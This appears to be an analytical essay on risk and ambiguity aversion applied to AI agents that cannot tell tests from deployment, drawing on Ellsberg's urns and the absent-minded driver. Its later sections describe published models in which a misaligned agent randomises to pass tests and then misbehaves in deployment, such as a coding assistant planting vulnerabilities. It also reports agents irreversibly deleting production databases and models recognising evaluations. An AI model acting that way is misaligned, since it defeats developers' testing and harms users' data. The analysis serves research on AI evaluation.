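# One Policy for Test and Deployment: When Risk Aversion Gives the Caution of Worst-Case Reasoning

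## Risk, unknown odds and an agent that cannot tell a test from real use

Decision theory has two explanations for why someone might turn down a gamble. They may be risk averse, meaning that they know the odds but give a large loss more weight than a gain of the same size, or ambiguity averse, meaning that they don't know the odds and plan for unfavourable ones. The difference matters for AI agents because developers test an agent in simulated settings and then run many copies of it at once. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from real use has to behave the same way in both, and if all the copies rely on the same mistaken assumption, they all fail together. In effect the agent faces one very large bet, and an observer who sees it act cautiously may not be able to tell whether the reason is risk aversion or ambiguity aversion.

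Suppose a company asks an agent to run a conversion script that irreversibly overwrites a customer's database. The database may be the live one or a test copy that contains nothing of value. Many other instances of the agent (an instance is one run of the agent on one input) are asked to run the same script for other customers. The script will make every live database a little faster if it works, but will permanently delete records from all of them if it has a fault.

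Running the script is the bold action here, and leaving the database alone is the cautious one. No instance knows whether the script has a fault. This is a shared unknown, a single fact that the outcomes of all deployed instances depend on. Each instance also has location uncertainty, meaning that it does not know whether it is in a test with a copy of the database or in deployment with the real one.

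Mistakes of both sorts have already destroyed people's data. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American maker of car rental software, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported. The agent had been working in staging, a replica where developers test changes. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion also took the latest backups, because the cloud host kept them on the same storage volume as the live data. PocketOS's founder had not known the host did this, and its other customers could have lost backups the same way. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил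 о своей ошибке*, reported that another model had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Researchers have begun to look for location uncertainty in agents' written reasoning. *Trilemma* (2026) uses judges that see only an agent's reasoning and label whether the agent treats the situation as an evaluation or as a real workplace. Labelling takes some care because an agent may write "test" or "scenario" about events inside its task without doubting that the task is real.

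### Expected utility and risk aversion

The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome x a number u(x) for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest sum. A Bayesian agent attaches a single probability to every uncertain fact and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Its starting probabilities are its prior.

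In this theory, the shape of an agent's utility function u entirely determines its attitude to risk. Say an agent owns 100 units of money and its utility is the square root of what it owns. Someone offers it a bet on a fair coin in which it gains 69 units on heads and loses 64 on tails. On average the bet adds 2.5 units. But heads would leave the agent with 169 units (utility 13) and tails with 36 (utility 6), so the bet's expected utility is 9.5. The agent declines, because keeping its 100 units has utility 10.

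It does so because the square root rises more and more slowly. Gaining 69 units would add 3 units of utility, while losing 64 would remove 4. A utility function with this shape is concave, and it makes an expected-utility maximiser risk-averse. The bet's certainty equivalent, which is the sure holding the agent would value exactly as much as the bet, is 90.25, whose square root is 9.5.

If both stakes shrink to a tenth, so that the agent gains 6.9 or loses 6.4, expected utility is about 10.007 and the same agent accepts. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the agent judges small bets roughly by their average payoff. It therefore takes one small bet but refuses ten copies of it if a single coin toss decides all ten.

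### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

The probabilities for a fair coin are known. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which the probabilities are unknown and many reasonable people choose in a way that no assignment of probabilities can explain.

The simpler of his two examples has two urns, each with 100 balls that are either black or red. Urn A contains 50 of each, but you are not told the mix in urn B. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and get $100 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

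No probability q of drawing black from urn B fits both preferences. Preferring black from A to black from B means that q is below one half, while preferring red from A to red from B means that 1 − q is below one half, so q is above one half.

Risk aversion does not help either. On a single draw, each of these bets pays either $100 or nothing, so its expected utility depends only on the chance of winning, whatever the shape of u. A very risk-averse Bayesian therefore ranks the four bets exactly as a risk-neutral one does.

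Ellsberg described the usual choices as "deliberate and orderly" and did not consider them a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same choices, although they violate his own axioms. Economists still use the name ambiguity for uncertainty in which the agent has no single known probability to go on.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, supplied a rule that does fit. The agent has too little information to settle on one prior, so it treats a whole set of priors as possible. For each option it works out the expected utility under every prior in the set and keeps the lowest figure. Then it picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. Written out, with C for the set of priors, an option f scores

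min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and let the chance of black in urn B be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Then:

- A bet on urn A, either colour, scores 0.5, since the chance of winning is one half under every prior.
- A bet on urn B scores 0.4, either colour: black does worst when the chance of black is 0.4, and red does worst when it is 0.6.

So the maxmin agent prefers urn A for both colours. It avoids the contradiction because the least favourable prior changes with the bet. The agent is pessimistic only about probabilities. It values a bet on urn A at 0.5, even though that bet, too, can win nothing. If the set contains only one prior, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

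Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose as if it followed the rule, with some utility function and some set of priors. Two of the conditions are distinctive. The first weakens a requirement of standard theory, that a preference between two options must survive when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's prospects do not depend on the unknown. The second condition is that an agent indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Urn B shows why an agent might like the mixture more. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The maxmin agent therefore values the mixture at 0.5, but either colour by itself at only 0.4.

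The theorem recovers the set of priors from the agent's existing preferences. But someone building an agent has to choose the set, and much of the agent's caution depends on that choice. If the range were 0.49 to 0.51 instead of 0.4 to 0.6, the agent would give up almost nothing to avoid urn B.

### The absent-minded driver

Neither rule so far deals with an agent that does not know where it is. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a game theory example of such an agent. A driver in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and the driver knows that on reaching one they will not remember whether they have already passed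 the other.

The driver would like to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. This plan is unavailable because both exits belong to one information set, a group of situations that the decision maker cannot tell apart, and a strategy assigns one action to the whole set. Always turning off yields 0, and always continuing yields 1.

Randomising does better. Let the driver continue with probability p at any exit they come to. They get home if they continue once and then turn off, which has probability p(1 − p), and they end up at the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

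4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. This plan is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth almost as much, 1.25.

The puzzle arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders the plan. A driver following the best plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit they should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if the driver keeps that belief fixed and recalculates the best p, the answer drops to 1/3. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would earn only 1 on average. The recalculation changes p at the current exit and any later one, but it keeps a belief about location that was justified only by the old p.

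Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that no inconsistency follows. According to Arbital, a website that explains decision theory, their analysis is that the driver's action now has no effect on what they do at the other exit. If they continue with probability 2/3 there, they gain nothing by changing their action here, so the original plan stands. Checking for gains from a one-off change is useful, but in larger problems a policy can pass this check and still not be the best available. For this reason, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats policies that pass as a relaxed substitute for optimal ones. The safe procedure is to value the whole plan from the start, as the driver does at the bar.

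An agent that cannot tell two situations apart chooses a single policy, a rule that fixes what it does in both. This is true even if the agent forgets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading, due to Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act on the same instructions. That describes the instances of an AI agent fairly well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that cannot distinguish testing from deployment in this way, with one probability of acting that applies to every input in both. Testers may even want to create this situation. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who deliberately obscures whether a task is real or part of a test.

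### One large bet and two kinds of caution

In the database example, no instance can decide to run the script only on test copies. The available policies are to run it, not to run it, or to run it with some probability. If the policy is to run it, every deployed instance does, and any fault in the script affects them all. The agent should therefore weigh the sum of the consequences across all deployed instances.

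A Bayesian with concave utility over the aggregate may refuse this bet because the stakes are so large, just as the agent with 100 units refused ten small bets on one coin. A maxmin agent may refuse it because some prior in its set makes a fault likely. A result by Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) suggests that this overlap is more than a coincidence. In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, they proved that a risk-averse Bayesian who bets on several positively correlated draws from Ellsberg's urns at once will prefer the known urn, as an ambiguity-averse person does. No utility function can produce that preference on a single draw, as the urn example showed, so risk aversion can replace ambiguity aversion only in some problems.

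Let X be the aggregate that a policy produces. One agent has a single prior P₀ and a concave utility function u, and picks the policy with the highest E_P₀[u(X)]. The other is risk-neutral about X but has a set of priors C, and uses the maxmin rule, picking the policy with the highest min over P in C of E_P[X]. Is there a concave u that leads the first agent to the second agent's choices, and for which payoffs is there none?

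## Writing down the decision: test, deployment and one policy

To compare the two agents in the database example, suppose that running the script gains 1 for each customer if it works and loses 2 for each customer if it has a fault. Leaving the database alone gives 0. The agent puts the chance of a fault at 0.1, and the company deploys N instances.

For a single customer, running the script is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. But every customer gets the same script, so under the bold policy the aggregate X is N with probability 0.9 and −2N with probability 0.1. With 100 deployed instances, X is either +100 or −200, with an average of 70.

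An agent that is risk-neutral about the aggregate runs the script, as it would at any chance of a fault below one third. A risk-averse Bayesian runs it if 0.9u(N) + 0.1u(−2N) is greater than u(0), which depends on its utility function u.

This calculation does not include tests. How to add them depends on how testing and deployment are connected, and modellers can easily confuse arrangements that have quite different consequences.

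### Everything is a test, or everything is real

Imagine that the company has built a full replica of its customers' systems. Either all the instances are working on the replica or all of them are working on live databases, and the agent doesn't know which. Let t be the probability that it is the replica. Nothing that happens there has consequences, so X is 0 whatever the agent does. The expected utility of the bold policy is

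t·u(0) + (1 − t)·[0.9u(N) + 0.1u(−2N)],

while the cautious policy has utility u(0) in either case. The difference between them is

(1 − t)·[0.9u(N) + 0.1u(−2N) − u(0)].

Unless the agent is certain that it is in a test, 1 − t is positive, so the sign depends only on the expression in square brackets, which doesn't contain t. The agent should therefore choose as if everything were real, whatever its utility function. A high probability of being in a test is no reason to run the script, because it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor. With t = 0.5 and 100 instances, the average value of the bold policy falls from 70 to 35, while the alternative is still worth 0.

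The result relies on two assumptions. The first is that tests have no consequences for the agent. If the agent loses c by running the script in a test, a risk-neutral agent runs it only when (1 − t) × 0.7N is larger than t × c, so the decision again depends on the probability of being tested.

The other assumption is that 0.1 is the chance of a fault *given that the databases are real*. This is easier to get wrong, since testers often plant faults on purpose. If the script has a fault in half of all trials and a tenth of all live rollouts, and three rollouts in four are trials, then 40% of the scripts the agent meets are faulty. An agent that used 0.4 in its calculation would value the script at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 per customer and refuse to run it. But the planted faults harm nobody, so the agent should use 0.1, which makes the script worth 0.7 per customer. A developer who saw the refusal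 could easily mistake this error about probabilities for risk aversion.

### Tests and deployment both happen

More often, a company both tests and deploys the agent, so test and deployed instances certainly both exist. Suppose 900 instances work on test copies and 100 on live databases, and the agent knows these numbers. If an instance considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it should be 90% confident that its database is a copy.

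Under the bold policy, the aggregate is still +100 or −200, because the 900 tests add nothing to it. If the company ran 9,900 tests instead of 900, each instance would be 99% confident that it was in a test, but the aggregate would not change.

To see what location uncertainty does by itself, take away the doubt about the script. Suppose everyone knows that it works. The bold policy then produces exactly 100. There is no risk in that total, so concave utility has nothing to act on. Trouble starts if a modeller takes the instance's 10% chance of being live and turns it into a probability distribution over the total:

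| How the model treats location | Aggregate when all 1,000 instances run a script known to work |
|---|---|
| 100 instances are live and 900 are tests (correct) | 100 for certain |
| Each instance is live with probability 0.1, independently of the others | 100 on average, usually between about 80 and 120 |
| All 1,000 instances are live with probability 0.1, and otherwise none are | 1,000 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 |

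The two incorrect models contain risk that doesn't exist. This would affect a risk-averse agent but not a risk-neutral one, because the average is 100 in every row.

Such errors can change the decision. Suppose the script is known to speed up 60 of the 100 live databases, for a gain of 1 each, and to slow down the other 40, for a loss of 1 each, but nobody can tell beforehand which are which. Running it everywhere yields a certain net gain of 20. An instance that considered only its own database would see a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1, and if it were risk-averse enough, it would not run the script. If every instance reasoned this way, together they would give up the certain gain of 20.

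*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same distinction. It studies AI agents that watch simulations of their own interaction before acting, and that may be inside such a simulation themselves. These agents know how their world works, including how the simulations work, and are unsure only of their own position, an uncertainty that philosophers call self-locating. The paper contrasts this with the question of whether humans live in a simulation, where the answer would change our picture of the world as well as our place in it. The replica example is closer to the human case, because an agent that discovered it was on the replica would learn that no live database was at stake anywhere. The expected utility in that example therefore includes t, even though t drops out of the comparison.

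With the doubt about the script restored, X is again +100 or −200, depending on a single fact about the script. If every deployed instance knew that its database was live and ran the script anyway, the two totals and their probabilities would be the same. The correlated bet therefore comes from the instances' shared uncertainty about the script. Uncertainty about location only commits the agent to one policy for test copies and live databases.

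### A gate between test and deployment

So far the tests have had no influence on what happens afterwards, but companies usually test an agent to decide whether to deploy it. Suppose a company deploys an agent only if it leaves the database alone in the test, and the agent's policy is deterministic, so it does the same thing every time it sees the same input. If the policy is bold, the agent fails the test, the company never deploys it, and X is 0. If the policy is cautious, the agent passes, its instances leave the customers' databases alone, and X is again 0. The two policies tie, and the large bet is gone because the company never deploys an agent that would take it.

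Any further benefit from deployment breaks the tie in favour of caution. If each deployed instance also does other work worth 0.1, the cautious policy is worth 0.1N for certain, while the bold policy is still worth 0. Every agent that values this work then prefers to be cautious, including a risk-neutral one that is sure the script works. That agent's caution comes from neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion. Anyone who wants to use an agent's behaviour to distinguish the two must first rule out a gate, real or imagined by the agent, as the cause of its caution.

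A gate can also favour the bold policy. A company that wants the job done may deploy only agents that run the script. An agent with the cautious policy is then never deployed, and one with the bold policy faces the full original bet.

It also matters whether the gate depends on the agent's action or on the result. Suppose a fault would show up on the test copy and the company would then hold the agent back. The bold policy now gains N if the script is good and 0 if it is faulty, so there is no loss to be cautious about. If the test reveals a fault only with probability d, the chance of the large loss is 0.1 × (1 − d). The value of d depends on whether the test copy shares the feature that does the damage. For example, a test copy without its own backups could hardly have revealed the flaw that made PocketOS lose its latest backups.

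### How published models draw the tree

The published models of this situation mostly concern a *misaligned* agent, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developer's. All of these models center on a gate.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, chance first decides whether the agent is aligned or misaligned, and only the agent learns which. The agent then goes through T tests, choosing in each between an action the developer considers good and one the developer considers bad. The developer looks at the results and decides whether to deploy the agent for one real task with the same two actions. All T tests and the real task belong to one information set, so the agent has a single probability c of taking the good action in each of them. A misaligned agent gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it. If deployed, it gets −1 for the good action and R > 0 for the bad one, so it would rather not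 be deployed than take the good action in the real task.

Suppose the developer deploys only after a perfect record. The misaligned agent's expected payoff is the chance of passing every test times the value of the real task:

c^T × [(1 − c)R − c].

If it always takes the bad action it gets 0, and if it always takes the good one it gets −1. It does better by randomising, with

c = TR / ((T + 1)(R + 1)).

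For R = 1 and a single test, c is 1/4, and the agent passes a quarter of the time. With ten tests, c rises to about 0.45, but the agent has to pass all ten, which happens about once in 2,700 attempts.

Kovařík and colleagues work through a larger example, an AI coding assistant that can either write secure code or slip in vulnerabilities. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no vulnerability, uses the assistant 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gets 1 for each deployed use in which it plants a vulnerability, v for each deployed use in which it complies, and 0 if the company never deploys it. (They write v as u with a subscript; here u is the utility function.) Its expected total is

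c^1000 × [(1 − c) + cv] × 10,000.

The number of deployed uses multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best c. If v is 0, the best policy is to comply with probability 1,000/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten vulnerabilities. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with an AI that doesn't adapt to the tests and misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1%. If a misaligned assistant would behave that way, and the company initially gave even odds that its assistant was misaligned, a perfect record would bring those odds below 1 in 20,000.

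The two models differ less than they seem to. If you divide the payoffs in the model of Chen and colleagues by R, you get those of the coding assistant with v = −1/R, and the formula for the best c is the same. Everything turns on how the agent values good behaviour in deployment compared with not being deployed at all. With 1,000 tests:

| Value of complying in deployment (v) | Best probability of complying | Chance of passing every test |
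|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 0.50 | practically zero |
| 0 | about 0.999 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% |

In the bottom row the assistant never misbehaves, because it has too much to lose. The switch happens at v = 1/1,001, so even a slight preference for deployment is enough. The database example showed the same effect, where other work worth 0.1 per instance made the cautious policy best for everyone.

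The simulation problems in the benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues treat the tester as a chance event with fixed probabilities. In their simplest case, the tester simulates the agent with probability 4/5, and at most twice, before deployment. The agent gets 0 if it ever acts badly in a simulation. In deployment it gets 10 for the bad action and 1 for the good one. If chance decides afresh before each simulation, a policy that takes the good action with probability c is worth

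(10 − 9c) × (0.2 + 0.16c + 0.64c²).

The second factor is the chance of reaching deployment, which starts at 0.2 because there is no test one time in five. The product is largest at c ≈ 0.55, where it is about 2.43. Always acting badly is worth only 2, but it passes the check for one-off changes because switching to the good action at a single point would lower the payoff slightly. Someone who relied on that check alone could therefore settle for a policy worth 2 instead of 2.43.

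Other problems in the benchmark have several test scenarios and several rounds of deployment. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as problems grow. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on simulation problems with more than roughly 100,000 nodes. On the problems in the main results whose best value was known, simpler methods that improve the policy step by step also reached that value, which is encouraging for solving larger models.

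### Adding the shared unknown

These agents all maximise an expected payoff that comes only from deployment. Chen and colleagues' model has a single real task, so there is no total across tasks to be risk-averse about. Kovařík and colleagues' model has 10,000 uses, but the payoff is proportional to the number of vulnerabilities. In Tewolde and colleagues' model, the agent maximises the expected sum of the payoffs from each round. The agents are all risk-neutral about their total payoff and know all the probabilities.

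The agents also know what their actions will do. Chen and colleagues mention that one can read their payoffs as depending on a hidden state of the world that determines which action is good, but in that reading the AI observes the state. The database agent does not.

So none of these models contains the large bet. The coding assistant faces one all-or-nothing risk, since it loses all 10,000 deployed uses if it makes a single bad draw in testing, but this risk comes from the gate and the assistant's own randomising.

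The tree for the database example starts with a chance move that settles whether the script has a fault. The agent's information set must extend across both branches, because no instance sees the outcome of that move. Each path's utility is u applied to the total of the consequences for all deployed instances, and a policy's value is the average of these utilities over the paths. Applying u to each customer's outcome separately and then adding would instead give N × [0.9u(1) + 0.1u(−2)], and N could no longer affect the choice. That formula would be right for an agent that doesn't care about the total, but whether an agent cares about the total depends on its utility function, not on the tree.

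The tree must also change if instances can sometimes tell whether they are in a test or in deployment. Chen and colleagues let each input carry a signal about this, and the policy sets a separate probability for each signal. They prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent almost surely, provided that every signal has at least some fixed probability of appearing in a test. If the agent took the good action almost always after every signal, deployment would have negative value for it. It must therefore misbehave fairly often after at least one signal, and that signal will keep appearing over a long series of tests. In a version with two noisy signals, the number of tests at which their solution starts to apply grows in proportion to τ/(1 − τ), where τ is the probability that the signal is right during a test. That ratio is 9 when the signal is right 90% of the time and 99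 when it is right 99% of the time.

The guarantee fails if real use can contain something that never occurs in a test. Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned agent's best policy may then be to comply in every test, so that further testing reveals nothing more. In the version Chen and colleagues analyse, testing still exposes the agent in the long run if the chance that something in deployment reveals it is not a test is below 1/(R + 1), which is one half for R = 1.

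### How well current models fit

A single information set covering every test and every deployment is an idealisation, and recent measurements give some idea of how far current models are from it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether 12 language models could tell transcripts of 413 evaluations from transcripts of 333 real interactions. Their main measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall.

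These figures don't measure how often a model is right about a single transcript. If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, 0.76 would correspond to about 69% correct answers and 0.89 to about 81%. Both are far better than guessing, but a model would still misjudge roughly 19% to 31% of transcripts.

Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, although this assumes that models answer honestly. The limit applies to the models they tested, and stronger ones have appeared since. The measurement is also somewhat noisy. The model that produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have had no effect. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose work Li and colleagues build on, found a best score of 0.83 across all their transcripts and 0.95 on agentic tasks, but they used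 a different collection of transcripts, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, and that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere, and that readers should weigh this absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that in about half of the runs of one prominent safety test, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra doubted the task was real.

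It seems sensible to split the database agent's one information set into at least two, one for inputs that look real to the agent and one for inputs that look like tests. If the agent is right 80% of the time, then of 100 live databases, 80 look real and 20 look like copies. A policy of running the script only on apparent copies still puts those 20 customers at risk together, for a total of +20 or −40. This bet is smaller than before, but the same unknown fact still decides the outcome for all 20.

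The other premise is that instances with the same weights act alike. Given identical inputs, they share one policy by definition, although that policy may involve randomising. But deployed instances get different prompts, and the wording can make a large difference. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks. When asked about the motive behind the interaction, the model almost never identified the transcripts as evaluations, with scores of 0.00 to 0.05. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it scored above 0.89. These are judgements rather than actions, but they show that a model's answer to one prompt may be a poor guide to its answer to another.

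The results in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, give a rough estimate of how often two runs of a model act the same way. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Two randomly chosen runs of Sol would therefore agree only about half the time, while all of Astra's runs agreed. The 48% could mean that Sol behaves differently on different tasks, or that its behaviour varies between samples on the same task. A model of the decision would need several information sets in the first case and a policy that randomises in the second.

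Disagreement among instances spreads the risk less than one might expect, because all the instances that run the script win or lose together. Suppose each of 100 deployed instances independently runs the script with probability 0.48. The number that run it will usually be within about ten of 48. If 48 do, the aggregate is +48 when the script works and −96 when it has a fault, which is about half as large a bet as if all 100 ran it.

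## Why a shared unknown makes a risk-averse Bayesian cautious

When many outcomes depend on the same unknown fact, their total can be far riskier than if they were independent with the same odds. Halevy and Feltkamp used this to explain why an agent with a single prior would make the usual choices between Ellsberg's urns. In their experiment, you choose an urn and a colour as in Ellsberg's, but someone then draws two balls from that urn instead of one, putting the first back before drawing the second. You win $100 each time your colour comes up.

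Say you bet on red. With the known urn, each draw wins with probability 1/2 regardless of the other, so you win nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4.

You need a prior for the unknown urn, and Halevy and Feltkamp treat every possible mix as equally likely. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of two reds is p². The average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/3 (0.335 with exactly 101 possible mixes). By symmetry, two blacks are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one ball of each colour.

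| Total winnings | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both urns pay $100 on average, but the extremes are more likely with the unknown urn because wins tend to come together, and so do losses. If the first ball is red, the urn probably contains a lot of red balls, so the chance that the second is also red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Subtracting the expected utility of the known urn from that of the unknown one leaves

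(1/12) × [u(0) + u(200) − 2u(100)].

The expression in brackets is negative for any strictly concave u, because the second $100 adds less utility than the first. So every risk-averse Bayesian prefers the known urn. The same calculation applies to black, so the agent prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do.

The uniform prior simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Under any prior that treats the two colours alike, the unknown urn yields $0 and $200 with probability 1/4 + V each, where V is the variance of p. For the uniform prior, V is 1/12. V is 0 only if the agent is certain of an even mix, in which case it is indifferent between the urns.

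The argument also covers Ellsberg's other example, as Halevy and Feltkamp showed in a 1999 working paper. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose there are two draws and the agent considers every share of black balls from 0 to 2/3 equally likely. The chances of winning zero, one and two times are then 12/27, 12/27 and 3/27 for red, and 13/27, 10/27 and 4/27 for black. The average number of wins is the same, but the bet with unknown odds again has the wider spread, so a risk-averse agent prefers red. In the second pair of bets, "black or yellow" has the known odds, so the agent switches sides, as most people do.

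### What avoiding the unknown urn is worth

An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings would accept a certain $73 or so in place of two bets on the known urn, and about $65 in place of two bets on the unknown urn. It would still choose the known urn if that urn held only 47 red balls, but not if it held 46.

Halevy and Feltkamp found an upper limit on this premium that holds for all risk-averse agents. Suppose the known urn holds only 42 red balls. Two bets on red then pay nothing with probability 0.336 and $200 with probability 0.176. The unknown urn is slightly less likely to pay nothing and much more likely to pay $200, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, however much they dislike risk. A risk-averse agent will therefore give up at most 8 percentage points per draw, or $16 of the $100 it can expect to win in total.

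This ceiling depends on the uniform prior. If Halevy and Feltkamp assume only that the prior treats the colours alike, the figure of 42 red balls drops to 29, and the ceiling rises to 21 percentage points. In the extreme case, the agent thinks the urn is either all red or all black, so it expects a 50% chance of winning nothing.

The ceiling also depends on the number of draws. The same reasoning gives about 29 percentage points for ten draws and more than 45 for a hundred. An agent that cared only about winning at least once in a hundred draws would choose a known urn with five red balls over the unknown one. That preference is absurd for most purposes, but it means that the modest figure of 8 points is a poor guide for an agent with thousands of instances.

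### Why individual luck averages out

With r draws from the unknown urn, every number of wins from 0 to r is equally likely under the uniform prior. Halevy and Feltkamp derive this with an integral, but it also follows from ranking random numbers. The chance of winning, p, is a random number between 0 and 1. We can give each draw its own random number from the same range and count the draw as a win if its number is below p. Among these r + 1 numbers, p is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, and the number of wins is how many of the others lie below it.

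For r = 100, the standard deviation is about 29 wins with the unknown urn and 5 with the known one. The chance of fewer than 40 wins is about 40% with the unknown urn and under 2% with the known one.

The difference comes from two kinds of luck. Even if you knew the mix, you would not know which balls would come up, and you also don't know the mix. The variance of the number of wins W is the sum of a term for each:

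Var(W) = r × E[p(1 − p)] + r² × Var(p).

The first term grows in proportion to r, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. The second grows with the square of r, because an unfavourable mix makes every draw worse, with no cancellation. Schneeweiss (1999), in *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling*, used the same decomposition for the average gain per draw. Dividing by r² turns the first term into E[p(1 − p)]/r, which goes to zero as r grows, and the second into Var(p), which does not depend on r.

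The table gives the standard deviation of the share of draws that win, in percentage points, with a uniform prior for the unknown urn:

| Number of draws | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 41 |
| 10 | 16 | 32 |
| 100 | 5 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 29 |

In the first row, the urns are equally risky because the two terms always add up to 1/4 on a single draw if the average of p is one half. How much of the uncertainty is about the mix makes no difference. This is why risk aversion couldn't explain Ellsberg's original experiment.

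Schneeweiss worked this out for a quadratic utility function, u(x) = (1 + a)x − ax², where x is the average gain and a, between 0 and 1, measures risk aversion. With many draws, the unknown urn is worth less than the known one by a × Var(p), so the gap is larger when the agent is more risk-averse or knows less about the mix. The gap levels off as the number of draws grows because Schneeweiss applied utility to the average gain. If an agent cares about the total gain instead, the stakes keep growing with each draw.

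Halevy and Feltkamp also credit Gordon Hazen, who showed in 1992 that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser will avoid the unknown urn if it must set a policy for repeated Ellsberg bets. Hazen and Schneeweiss both dealt only with Ellsberg's examples and assumed particular kinds of utility function.

*Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (2026) drops the assumptions of even odds and a symmetric prior. It compares n draws that share an unknown success rate with n independent draws at a known rate equal to its average, and proves that for any n and any prior, risk-averse agents never prefer the draws with the shared unknown. If the success rate were known to be q, the expected utility of the total would be a concave function of q. By Jensen's inequality, averaging that function over an uncertain q can't give more than its value at the average q. The proof then uses a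 1956 theorem by Hoeffding to extend the comparison to independent draws whose known chances differ.

### The general theorem

Halevy and Feltkamp's main theorem applies to more than win-or-lose bets. Suppose the odds of two bets, f and g, depend on an unknown fact, and a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser with a single prior is indifferent between two draws of f and two draws of g. A mixture of the bets uses f with probability α and g otherwise, chosen separately on each draw. The agent strictly prefers two draws of the mixture to two draws of f if, whatever the unknown fact is, either the two bets have the same odds or one of them is better for anyone who prefers more money to less.

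Bets on red and on black from the unknown urn satisfy this condition. If the urn has more red balls than black, red is the better bet for everyone, and if it has more black balls, black is. With an even mix, the two bets are equally good. Tossing a fair coin before each draw to choose the colour is as good as betting on the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed a preference for such mixtures in their theorem, and economists often use it to define ambiguity aversion, but here it follows from risk aversion.

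The theorem holds because of where the mixture's two draws can come from. Both come from f with probability α², and both come from g with probability (1 − α)². The agent is indifferent between those cases, so whether it likes or dislikes the mixture depends only on the remaining case, in which one draw comes from each bet.

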